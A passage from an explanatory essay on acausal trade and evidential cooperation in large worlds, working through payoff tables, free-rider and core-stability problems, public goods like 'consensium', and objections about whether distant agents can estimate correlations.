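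In a simple version, an agent loses no more utility by raising every partner's utility by x than by raising one partner's by x. The marginal loss is still x, but each unit of help now benefits n partners. If everyone gives x, each agent gains nx − x²/2, which is highest when x = n. The threshold is therefore n instead of 1, and each agent gains n²/2.

| Number of agents | Gain for each if they help partners separately | Gain for each if one act helps everyone |
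|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 5 | 50 |

If one of three agents drops out, the others lose half their gain in the middle column and three quarters of it in the last column. In the last column, they have one partner fewer and their remaining partner gives 1 instead of 2. This double decrease occurs even though nobody doubts that the remaining agents exist.

On the other hand, help that benefits everyone isn't wasted when some partners turn out not to exist. If each of n possible partners exists with probability q, each agent gives nq and expects to gain (nq)²/2, which depends only on the expected number of partners, nq. An agent with 100 possible partners at 10% each therefore expects to gain 50, the same as with ten certain partners.

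Few acts will help everyone equally. *Acausal trade* points out that green and blue each go well with staples, but a staple can't be entirely green and entirely blue. There may be families of compatible utilities that agents can promote together. An agent might belong to several trade networks, or it might do better to join only one. In the table, agents gain more from larger networks when acts are shared. If the eleven agents split into groups of six and five, each agent would gain 12.5 in the larger group or 8 in the smaller one, instead of 50.

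### Trade in a circle

Agents can also trade when no two of them have anything to exchange. Suppose agent 1 can help only agent 2, agent 2 only agent 3, and agent 3 only agent 1. With the usual costs, each gains ½ if all three give 1.

This arrangement makes it harder to deal with free riders, who take help without giving any. If agent 3 stops helping, it gains 1, agent 2 still gains ½, and agent 1 loses ½. Agent 1 can't respond by withholding help from agent 3, because it never gave agent 3 any. Agent 2 could, but agent 3's choice hasn't hurt agent 2.

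The circle can hold if agents base their help on how their partners treat others. The essay *reframing acausal trolling as acausal patronage* describes TrollBot, a program that helps a partner only if the partner helps a particular third party. Suppose agent 2 helps agent 3 only if agent 3 helps agent 1. If agent 3 can predict this, it gains ½ by helping agent 1 and nothing by refusing. Agent 2 has a reason to adopt this policy if agent 1 will help agent 2 only when the whole circle holds.

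Such policies are less reliable in larger circles. If each agent independently takes part with 90% probability, and one missing agent stops all the help, an agent that takes part receives help 81% of the time in a circle of three and 59% in a circle of six.

Correlated choices avoid this problem. Oesterheld describes a circle of six people, each of whom can keep $2 or give the next person $5. Whether each person should give depends only on how strongly their choice is linked to the choice of the person before them. Giving is worthwhile if it makes that person more than 40 percentage points more likely to give, however large the circle is.

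The same reasoning can work in a line, where nobody can help the first person. In a line of ten whose choices are perfectly correlated, a person who doesn't know their place has a 90% chance of having someone ahead of them. Giving is then worth $4.50 on average, compared with $2 for keeping the money. But if people know their places, the first has no reason to give. The second can predict this and keeps the money too, and so on down the line.

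### Groups that would do better alone

A free rider breaks its part of a deal while others keep theirs. A group of agents can also abandon the deal together for a smaller one, in which they help only each other. If they can't communicate, each member acts on the smaller deal because it expects the rest of the group to do the same.

Game theorists call an outcome stable in this sense if it is in the core, meaning that no group can make all its members better off by leaving. In Armstrong's model with n + 1 identical agents, the equal deal is in the core. Each agent gains n/2 under that deal, whereas the members of a group of m agents that left would gain only (m − 1)/2 each, which is less unless the group includes everyone.

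The Nash solution isn't always in the core, as Treutlein shows with three agents who have additive utilities. Each agent has three options, and each cell lists what one option contributes to the utilities of agents 1, 2 and 3.

| | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

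Without a deal, each agent takes its first option and gets 3. Under the Nash solution, agents 1 and 2 take their third option two thirds of the time and their second option otherwise, while agent 3 still takes its first option. Agents 1 and 2 then get about 4.33 each and agent 3 gets about 5.67, so agent 3 gains the most although it does nothing for the others.

The Nash solution favours agent 3 because it is easy to help. When agents 1 and 2 both switch from their second option to their third, each loses 1 and agent 3 gains 4. But if agents 1 and 2 always take their second option, they get 5 each whatever agent 3 does, so they would do better to leave agent 3 out of the deal.

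The problem arises because the fallback assumes that nobody trades if the three-way deal fails, but agents 1 and 2 could still trade with each other. Treutlein notes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem here. Stable deals exist, such as (5, 5, 3), but they all give agent 3 just the 3 it would get alone.

### When a deal harms an outsider

In that example, agent 3 loses nothing compared with no cooperation when the others leave it out. In another of Treutlein's examples, it does:

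| | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If all three agents pursue their own goals, they get (5, 5, 15), because agent 3 happens to benefit from what the others do for themselves. Treutlein supposes that agents 1 and 2 also share a goal. If they both take their second options to pursue it, they get 8 each, and agent 3 falls from 15 to 5.

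If agents 1 and 2 take their third options, the result is (6, 6, 17), which all three agents prefer to no cooperation. But agents 1 and 2 would leave this deal together to get 8 each. Any deal that those two wouldn't leave together gives agent 3 at most 10, and agent 3 would refuse that if it could get 15 by itself. So no deal is stable if a group that leaves can count on the others to pursue their own separate goals.

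Agent 3 can't really count on this, since agents 1 and 2 have every reason to cooperate without agent 3. Once agent 3 expects them to, it can secure only 5 alone, and (8, 8, 5) is stable. But agent 3 is then much worse off than it would be if nobody had thought of acausal trade.

Treutlein proves that with additive utilities, the core always contains at least one outcome if groups are pessimistic enough about outsiders. A group that leaves must assume that each outsider will treat each member as badly as any efficient deal open to that outsider, alone or with others, would allow. Under this assumption, outsiders may ignore the group's interests, but they don't make threats or harm the group out of spite. The proof builds on a 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf.

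The assumption may make leaving look less attractive than it is. Outsiders may be unable to give two members of the group their worst treatment at the same time, yet the group has to prepare for both. A group that predicted the outsiders' behavior more accurately might expect better treatment and leave a deal that the theorem counts as stable.

Treutlein also proposes a fallback based on the same pessimistic assumption. Each agent's fallback is the most it can get alone if all the others make the efficient deals that are worst for it. In the second example, this lowers agent 3's fallback from 15 to 5, so all three agents have a fallback of 5.

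He suggests that this would make the bargaining solution stable, but it doesn't in either of his examples. In the first, the fallback stays at (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution doesn't change. In the second, the Nash solution moves from (6, 6, 17) to (7, 7, 11), but agents 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving. The theorem guarantees that some stable deal gives every agent at least its new fallback, but the Nash solution may be a different deal.

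Another approach is to consider only stable deals from the start. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) maximise the product of the agents' gains over their individual fallbacks, and treat what groups could get on their own as a constraint. In Treutlein's first example, such a constraint leaves agent 3 with no gain.

The second example has a different difficulty, because two stable deals tie for the highest product when the fallback is (5, 5, 5). One gives the agents about (8.40, 6.42, 6.98). Agent 1 spends 40% of its effort on its own goals, which also benefits agent 3, and agent 2 always works on the shared goal. The other deal swaps agents 1 and 2. Averaging the two deals gives agents 1 and 2 about 7.41 each, which is again less than the 8 they could get by leaving. Since these two agents are in identical positions, isolated agents would need some further clue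 to choose between the deals.

### Serving the whole population

Critch argues that one-to-one deals are an inefficient way to trade acausally. An agent should instead work out what the population of traders values as a whole and produce that, so that many traders reward the agent at once. Paperclips would be a poor choice because few agents are likely to value them. Critch expects respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin or a country's borders, to have much wider appeal.

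In terms of the earlier table, this advice means looking for acts that help everyone. It also simplifies the modelling, because each agent needs only one estimate of what the group wants, even though eleven agents form 55 pairs. *Acausal trade* likewise predicts that popular utilities will attract more trade, and that this advantage will grow faster than their popularity when there is a double decrease.

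Critch thinks that such a population could also agree on norms against harming outsiders and refuse to trade with agents that break them. In Treutlein's second example, agents 1 and 2 each gain 2 by leaving the three-way deal. They would stay if each would lose more than 2 in trade with others by leaving. Agent 3 couldn't enforce this norm, because none of its options benefits agents 1 or 2, so agents outside the example would have to enforce it.

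Powerful agents may have less reason to follow such norms. One commenter on Critch's argument suggests that an agent that knew it was the most powerful would probably have no interest in acausal cooperation. Less powerful agents might then give more weight to the values of stronger ones to keep them in the deal, though this effect would be weaker if agents were unsure of their own rank.

The population may also divide into groups. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes a case in which four sets of values share one priority and four others share another, while a third priority appeals to some members of both groups. An agent that works on its own group's priority directly helps only that group. But its choice is also evidence that agents elsewhere are cooperating within their own groups, so a compromise can be widespread without everyone working on the same thing.

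### Goods that everyone values a little

Agents that mostly want different things may still share a goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) examines goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for such a good alone, but all would be better off if everyone paid.

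In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", which stands for anything everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

If everyone makes simulations, each person gets 1 unit of utility. If everyone makes consensium, each person gets a million galaxies of it. Each galaxy is worth a thousandth of a unit, so each person gets 1,000 units. The gain is large because each person's contribution benefits everybody.

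Trades between people with different goals rarely offer gains of this size. If two people each value resources linearly, even a product that is almost perfect for both can only roughly double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a product almost perfect for a hundred sets of values.

But free riding is tempting. If everyone else makes consensium, a person who makes simulations gets 1,000.999 units instead of 1,000. All million people could follow this reasoning and end up with 1 unit each.

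Forethought's other example has 10 billion people with total wealth of $100 trillion. A person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g,

where x is the person's spending on basic goods, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium, all in dollars.

| | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
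| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With coordination, each dollar that a person contributes leads to $10 billion of spending on consensium, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505. The change is abrupt, as with any constant marginal cost. If there were fewer than 5 billion people with the same preferences, they would spend nothing on consensium even with perfect coordination.

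### Can isolated agents pay for a shared good?

Isolated agents have no common government that could solve the free-rider problem by taxing them. They might instead use an imagined version of an assurance contract, in which each person pays only if enough others also agree to pay.

Forethought finds that such contracts often fail. Suppose that 1,000 people value consensium 1% as much as their own simulations, and that a contract takes effect if at least 90% of them sign. In the equilibrium where they all sign with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only 33% of the time. This happens because a signature changes the result only when exactly 899 others have signed. If more have signed, a person who refuses still gets the benefit without contributing.

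A contract can be unlikely to take effect even when everyone would gain a lot from it. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as their own simulations, a successful contract would give each person a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1, but it would take effect only about 0.001% of the time.

If a deal requires everyone to sign, nobody has a reason to free-ride, but one unexpected refusal ends the deal. Forethought thinks this might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others can read. But such agents could have a reason to change their preferences beforehand, so that they no longer wanted the good the deal would provide and nobody would ask them to contribute. If they all did this, nobody would contribute.

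ECL offers another way to get agents to contribute to shared goods. If an agent makes consensium rather than simulations of itself, it has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are also making consensium, which it values, rather than simulations of themselves, which are of no use to it. An agent can't expect the others to contribute while it keeps its own resources, so it has no reason to free-ride.

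A deal among many agents can hold even if their choices are only weakly correlated. Among a million people with the preferences from the galaxy example, suppose one person's contribution makes each of the others 1 percentage point more likely to contribute. That person's galaxy of consensium then comes with about 10,000 more on average, and together these are worth about ten times as much to that person as a galaxy of simulations. Contributing breaks even if the increase is about 0.1 percentage points. ECL also gives a single ruler of a planet a reason to contribute to shared goods, because the ruler's partners are elsewhere.

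Agents who care about their own kind of idiosyncratic good wherever it exists may have less reason to contribute. Their benefit depends on how many correlated agents share their wider goals for each one that shares their idiosyncratic goals. If one correlated agent in a hundred shares the idiosyncratic goals, this ratio is 100, which isn't enough for an agent who values those goals a thousand times as much as the wider ones. DiGiovanni suspects that agents are correlated mainly with those who share their values, which would make the ratio lower still. Forethought's researchers disagree with each other about how closely values and decision procedures are linked.

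The result also depends on people's preferences. Some people may spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods regardless of how much each dollar achieves, as many donors seem to do now, so coordination wouldn't change how much they give. A group that values the same things may also be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike.

Even people who all value a shared good may prefer to fund a narrower one. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as consensium, the shared good, and can cooperate with either 1 billion fellow nationalists or 10 billion people worldwide. For each dollar contributed, the national deal is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as the worldwide one. If the other nationalists have the same preferences, a deal in which everyone pays only for consensium isn't in the core, because the nationalists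 would do better by making their own deal.

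## Can agents know enough about each other to trade this way?

Alice will never observe Bob, so before she gives anything up for him, she has to estimate whether anyone like him exists, what he values, whether he cares about events in her part of the universe, what he could do for her and whether he trades at all. If she is 80% confident on each of these five points, and they are independent, her q is only about 0.33. Armstrong began his sequence expecting subtle theoretical problems, but concluded that most of the obstacles to acausal trade are practical ones like these.

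### What distant agents can do for each other

Oesterheld lists several conditions a trading partner must meet. It has to judge actions at least partly by their consequences, care about distant parts of the universe, have values that others can work out, and want something others can provide. Someone who wants less suffering anywhere meets this last condition, but someone who wants to eat ice cream herself doesn't, because no one in another universe can give it to her.

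Armstrong adds some less obvious cases. An agent might value large networks in which every member knows every other member's name. This goal is easy to describe, but a distant partner can't add to the agent's network, since the existing members could never learn the new members' names. An agent that cares about the average quality of some object is also hard to help, because extra copies can lower the average, whereas a partner can help an agent that cares about the total by making more.

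Two agents can also have directly opposed goals. If one wants more green things and the other wants fewer, each would rather its partner did nothing than pursue any mixture of the two goals, so they can offer each other only restraint.

Even when agents want compatible things, they may not know each other's options. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* imagines a partner who can pay $1 to give us $10, while we can send the partner any sum, and it is unclear how much we should send. The partner may also be able to give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might treat this free gift as the partner's default, while the partner treats giving nothing as its default. The two sides would then measure their gains from different starting points. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that such differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but the FAQ itself says they reduce the value of cooperating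 without destroying it.

### Agents that nobody expects

Distant partners know nothing about an agent as an individual. According to *Acausal trade*, they have at best a statistical picture of the universe, based on its likely initial conditions, the chance that life evolves and perhaps some simulations. An unusual agent can't tell them that it exists and deserves more of their help.

An agent's own existence can also mislead it about how much help to expect. Suppose that agents of type A make up either one in a thousand of all agents or one in a trillion, with a 1% prior probability for the higher figure. If an agent of type A treats its own existence as evidence in proportion to these frequencies, it becomes almost certain of the higher figure. Other agents don't have this evidence, so they expect type A to make up about one in 100,000 of the population. They therefore give its values about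 a hundredth of the weight it considers appropriate. Only other agents of type A share its estimate, and if they also share its values, it has nothing to trade with them.

Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a community of humans with the same utility function who choose one member to decide everything. By coincidence, that person's decision theory is unconnected to everyone else's. Distant agents can't know this, so they treat humanity the same way whatever the person decides, and humanity loses nothing by defecting. The community can't plan to exploit this, because a plan would make choosing such a person predictable.

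If every agent is unusual enough and has distinct enough values, Armstrong concludes, there may be no acausal trade at all.

### Can large numbers make up for the guesswork?

Armstrong thinks trade might survive mainly because the number of possible agents could be absurdly high. Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game shows how a larger number of agents helps. Each of 20 players can either take $5 or give $2 to every other player. Giving is worthwhile if it raises each other player's probability of giving by more than about 13 percentage points. With 20,000 players, an increase of about 0.013 percentage points would be enough.

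An agent with a small, independent chance of influencing each of a vast number of others can be confident that it influences many of them, so acausal trade doesn't have to be a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* illustrates this with an example from Oesterheld. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. If the chances were completely dependent, the agent would instead have a one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing everyone and would otherwise influence no one. According to the FAQ, complete dependence is unlikely unless the agent is already very confident in causal decision theory.

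A large number of potential helpers does less to offset a low probability of help if an agent has diminishing returns across the whole universe. Suppose each helper makes one object. An agent whose utility is the total number of objects is indifferent between one certain helper and a one in 10,000 chance of 10,000 helpers. But if its utility is the square root of the total, the certain helper has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble only 0.01.

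Agents also need some idea of what all these partners want. Oesterheld argues that we can get at least weak evidence about this, mainly from evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures evolve. Evolution presumably favours some values over others wherever it operates. But this evidence is too weak to settle specific questions. Oesterheld admits, for example, that using it to decide whether to support mass surveillance seems impractical. The evidence does support broader policies, such as promoting cooperation, moral reflection and tolerance of different values.

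The partners may also be a narrower group than all evolved civilisations and their successors. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that agents may fall into clusters that make decisions in different ways, and that agents may influence only others in their own cluster. Cooperation could still work if the values in a cluster were roughly typical of a larger population that was easier to study.

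### Do agents who reason alike also want the same things?

DiGiovanni suspects that agents are correlated mainly with those who share their values. If so, ECL gives them little reason to change what they do. His objection mainly concerns humans and early AIs, but he thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. He later wrote that this scepticism "basically holds up".

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, sets out a similar argument step by step. He wrote it in 2023, no longer stands by all of it and considers DiGiovanni's version better, but its premises are easy to examine:

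1. For Alice's choice to be evidence about someone else's, the two need more than compatible decision theories. They must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence.
2. Whatever makes two agents alike in these respects also tends to give them similar values.
3. The agents whose choices are linked to Alice's therefore mostly share her values. The exceptions have values that she can't predict.
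4. She has nothing to trade with agents who share her values, and she doesn't know how to help the exceptions.

So Alice should act as she would have if she had never heard of ECL.

Buhler supports the first premise by arguing that human reasoning is so unstable that Alice might respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood or on who told her. Even two versions of her on different days might not be linked. He supports the second with an analogy to evolution. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, the usual reason is common ancestry, and convergence from separate origins is much rarer. Similarly, an agent who decides as Alice does probably has a similar background, and so similar values.

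Having more agents doesn't answer this objection. In Treutlein's square-root example, suppose Alice's choice is 1% as good a guide to the choices of agents with the other values as to the choices of agents who share hers. Under the ideal deal, everyone spends 0.01% of their resources on the other values and gains about 0.005%. These percentages are the same for a thousand agents or a trillion, because a larger population also contains more agents who share Alice's values and spend less on those values when she does.

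A greater variety of values does help, however. In an extended version of the example with many value systems, let r be the strength of Alice's link to agents with one of the other value systems, divided by the strength of her link to agents who share her own. If everyone is in a position like hers, the deal is worth as much to her as multiplying the resources of all agents who share her values by

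1 + (the sum of r² over all the other value systems).

According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld estimates that ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying such resources by between 1.5 and 5. With one other value system, reaching 1.5 requires an r of about 0.71. If r is 0.25 for every other value system, it takes 8 of them to reach 1.5 and 64 to reach 5. If r is 0.01, it takes 5,000 to reach 1.5. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how quickly correlation falls as values diverge, which nobody has measured.

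Buhler's point about instability may be a weaker argument against trade than it seems. If Alice's choices are barely linked to her own choices on another day, they are also barely linked to those of distant agents who share her values. Instability then weakens her links to these agents as well as to agents with different values, and in a large universe the ratio between the two determines whether trade is worthwhile. Instability therefore makes trade less worthwhile only if it weakens her links to agents with different values more. The analogy with evolution gives some reason to expect this, but Buhler acknowledges that he relies on intuitions.

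Defenders of ECL reply by making the choice more abstract. Oesterheld argues that how well an agent reasons is separate from what it wants, so agents with different goals can reason alike about whether to cooperate. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that many kinds of agents will consider a general commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. If they are in similar positions when they decide, one agent's commitment is evidence that the others will commit too, even if they later face very different options.

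A comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* questions whether humans can make such a commitment. Suppose Alice later gets a chance to help distant values at some cost to her own. If she decides only then to help, her choice is evidence about agents in that situation, not about everyone who considered the general commitment. To get the wider benefit, her present decision must control her later one. She could try to ensure this by, for example, immersing herself in communities with other values. But the more specific her method, the fewer agents face a comparable choice. She might also find a flaw in the argument for ECL after her values had changed.

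Another worry is that Alice's choice may be linked to the choices of strange agents in ways she can't foresee, with good or bad results. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that any such links exist whether or not she tries to cooperate. This is a fair reply to the claim that ECL creates the problem, but it doesn't help her estimate r.

### Nobody can check a correlation

Martín Soto raises a problem that would remain even if agents had excellent evidence about each other. Suppose Alice predicts how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, and how likely if she doesn't. Only one of those conditions will come true, so the other prediction is never tested. If Alice and Bob are algorithms, asking what would follow from the choice Alice doesn't make is like asking which theorems would be true if the second digit of π were 9. No calculation can settle that question, because the digit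 isn't 9.

Agents learn to make such judgements by predicting mathematical facts that they can check. Very capable agents will probably reach the same beliefs about those facts. But they may use different methods, which can give different answers about what would have followed from a choice that nobody makes.

In one of Soto's examples, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes Bob will reciprocate. Her methods predict that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it, although Bob's methods predict that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and since Alice never made the commitment, neither finds out whose prediction was right. They could repeat this failure indefinitely without learning to avoid it.

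Such disagreements can matter even in a simple dilemma. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is better if the chance that the two choices match is above about 71%. If Alice estimates that chance at 80% and Bob estimates it at 60%, each makes the best choice given their own estimate when Alice cooperates and gets nothing, while Bob defects and gets $5.

Agents that interact repeatedly could sometimes try an option at random to learn how the other responds. A cooperative move might reveal that the other side would return it, though a defection could also end cooperation that was working. Isolated agents can't learn from such experiments because they don't see the results. They could try to reason about each other's methods instead, but that again involves predicting choices that may never be made.

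Although the argument casts doubt on the claim that ideal agents must agree, Soto doesn't think the problem is likely to prevent trade between superintelligences. He expects their methods to converge enough in practice, and puts the chance that they fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, assuming that coordinating is their only aim.

### What the common prior does

Treutlein's model avoids Soto's problem by assumption. Its dependency equilibria require all the agents to share one joint belief. If Alice and Bob have different beliefs about how their choices are linked, each may be carrying out an equilibrium that the other doesn't recognise.

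Treutlein also assumes a common prior over the types of agents that exist, where a type covers an agent's values and situation. This lets an agent work out its partners' beliefs from its own.

Suppose types 1 and 2 are equally likely under the prior, and an agent of type 1 thinks that 25% of the others are type 2. It can then infer that agents of type 2 think 25% of the others are type 1. If both types have a constant marginal cost of 0.5, they can't trade in a large population. Each gives the other type a third of the weight it gives its own, and 1/3 × 1/3 is less than 0.5 × 0.5.

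Without the common prior, agents of type 2 might instead think the two types are equally common. The product would then be 1/3 × 1, which is above 0.25, and both types could gain from a deal in which type 2 gave between 1.5 and 2 times as much as type 1. But an agent of type 1 can't tell from its own beliefs which case it is in. If it gives when type 2 doesn't, its help is wasted, and if it holds back when type 2 was willing to trade, both types lose the gains from the deal.

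Common knowledge rules out doubts about what the other agent believes, what it thinks the first agent believes, and so on. Such doubts can prevent a trade. Suppose two agents each have a constant marginal cost of 0.6, and each puts the chance that the other exists and would take part at 0.7, so both are willing to trade. Now suppose agent 1 suspects, with probability 20%, that agent 2 has a lower estimate and will give nothing. The chance of getting help in return is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is below 0.6, so agent 1 gives nothing. Agent 2 will also give nothing if it thinks agent 1 probably has this suspicion, even if agent 1 doesn't.

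Such doubts are most harmful where trade has a sharp cut-off, as it does here. Treutlein leaves the case without a common prior to future work, so nobody yet knows which bargaining solution such agents should use, or how much they would lose by disagreeing about it.

### Humans, programs and ideal reasoners

How much of the theory an agent can use depends on what links its choices to those of others.

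| Agent | What links its choice to others' | Results it can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads code | The other program's code | Program equilibria, cooperation by proof, renegotiation | Access to the code of a distant partner |
| Ideal reasoner | A calculation that both carry out | Nash solution, common weights, marginal-cost thresholds | A guarantee that others share its prior and judge correlations as it does |
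| Human | Resemblance | Dependency equilibria, conditions for gains in a large universe | Reliable estimates of the correlations |

The results for programs are the most rigorous, because the code shows how each program would respond to the other. But nobody can give agents in separate universes each other's code. For this reason, a commenter quoted in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* says the usual picture, in which two agents model each other, is badly misleading. Results about programs therefore apply to distant agents only as far as a trader can deduce how its partners reason. Duclaux and colleagues' experiment with partial signals shows that programs don't always need to identify each other exactly, but those programs knew the complete list of eight possible opponents.

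Ideal reasoners could deduce much more. If they know the same physics and have enough computing power, they may arrive at the same picture of which agents exist, which would make the assumptions behind the Nash solution and the thresholds more plausible. Soto's objection still applies to them. Knowing too much can also remove their reason to cooperate through ECL. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that if distant superintelligences already know everything about humans and their actions, those actions may be fixed from the superintelligences' point of view, so the superintelligences could not influence them.

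Humans can't read their own source code, let alone anyone else's. A commenter on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* explains that an AI that knows its own source code can ask what follows logically if that code outputs a particular action, but the commenter doesn't know how to apply this approach to humans. DiGiovanni replies that a human can ask what to expect if their brain goes through the process they call "deciding to do X", even if that description is vague.

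That is enough to apply evidential decision theory, but it doesn't supply the numbers a deal requires. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* assigns each civilisation in an analogous situation its own figure for how strongly our choice influences it. Humans can't reliably estimate these figures, so they can't calculate a threshold or a Nash solution precisely. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends that humans leave the details to the future and for now choose actions that would benefit a broad range of values while setting back their own only slightly.
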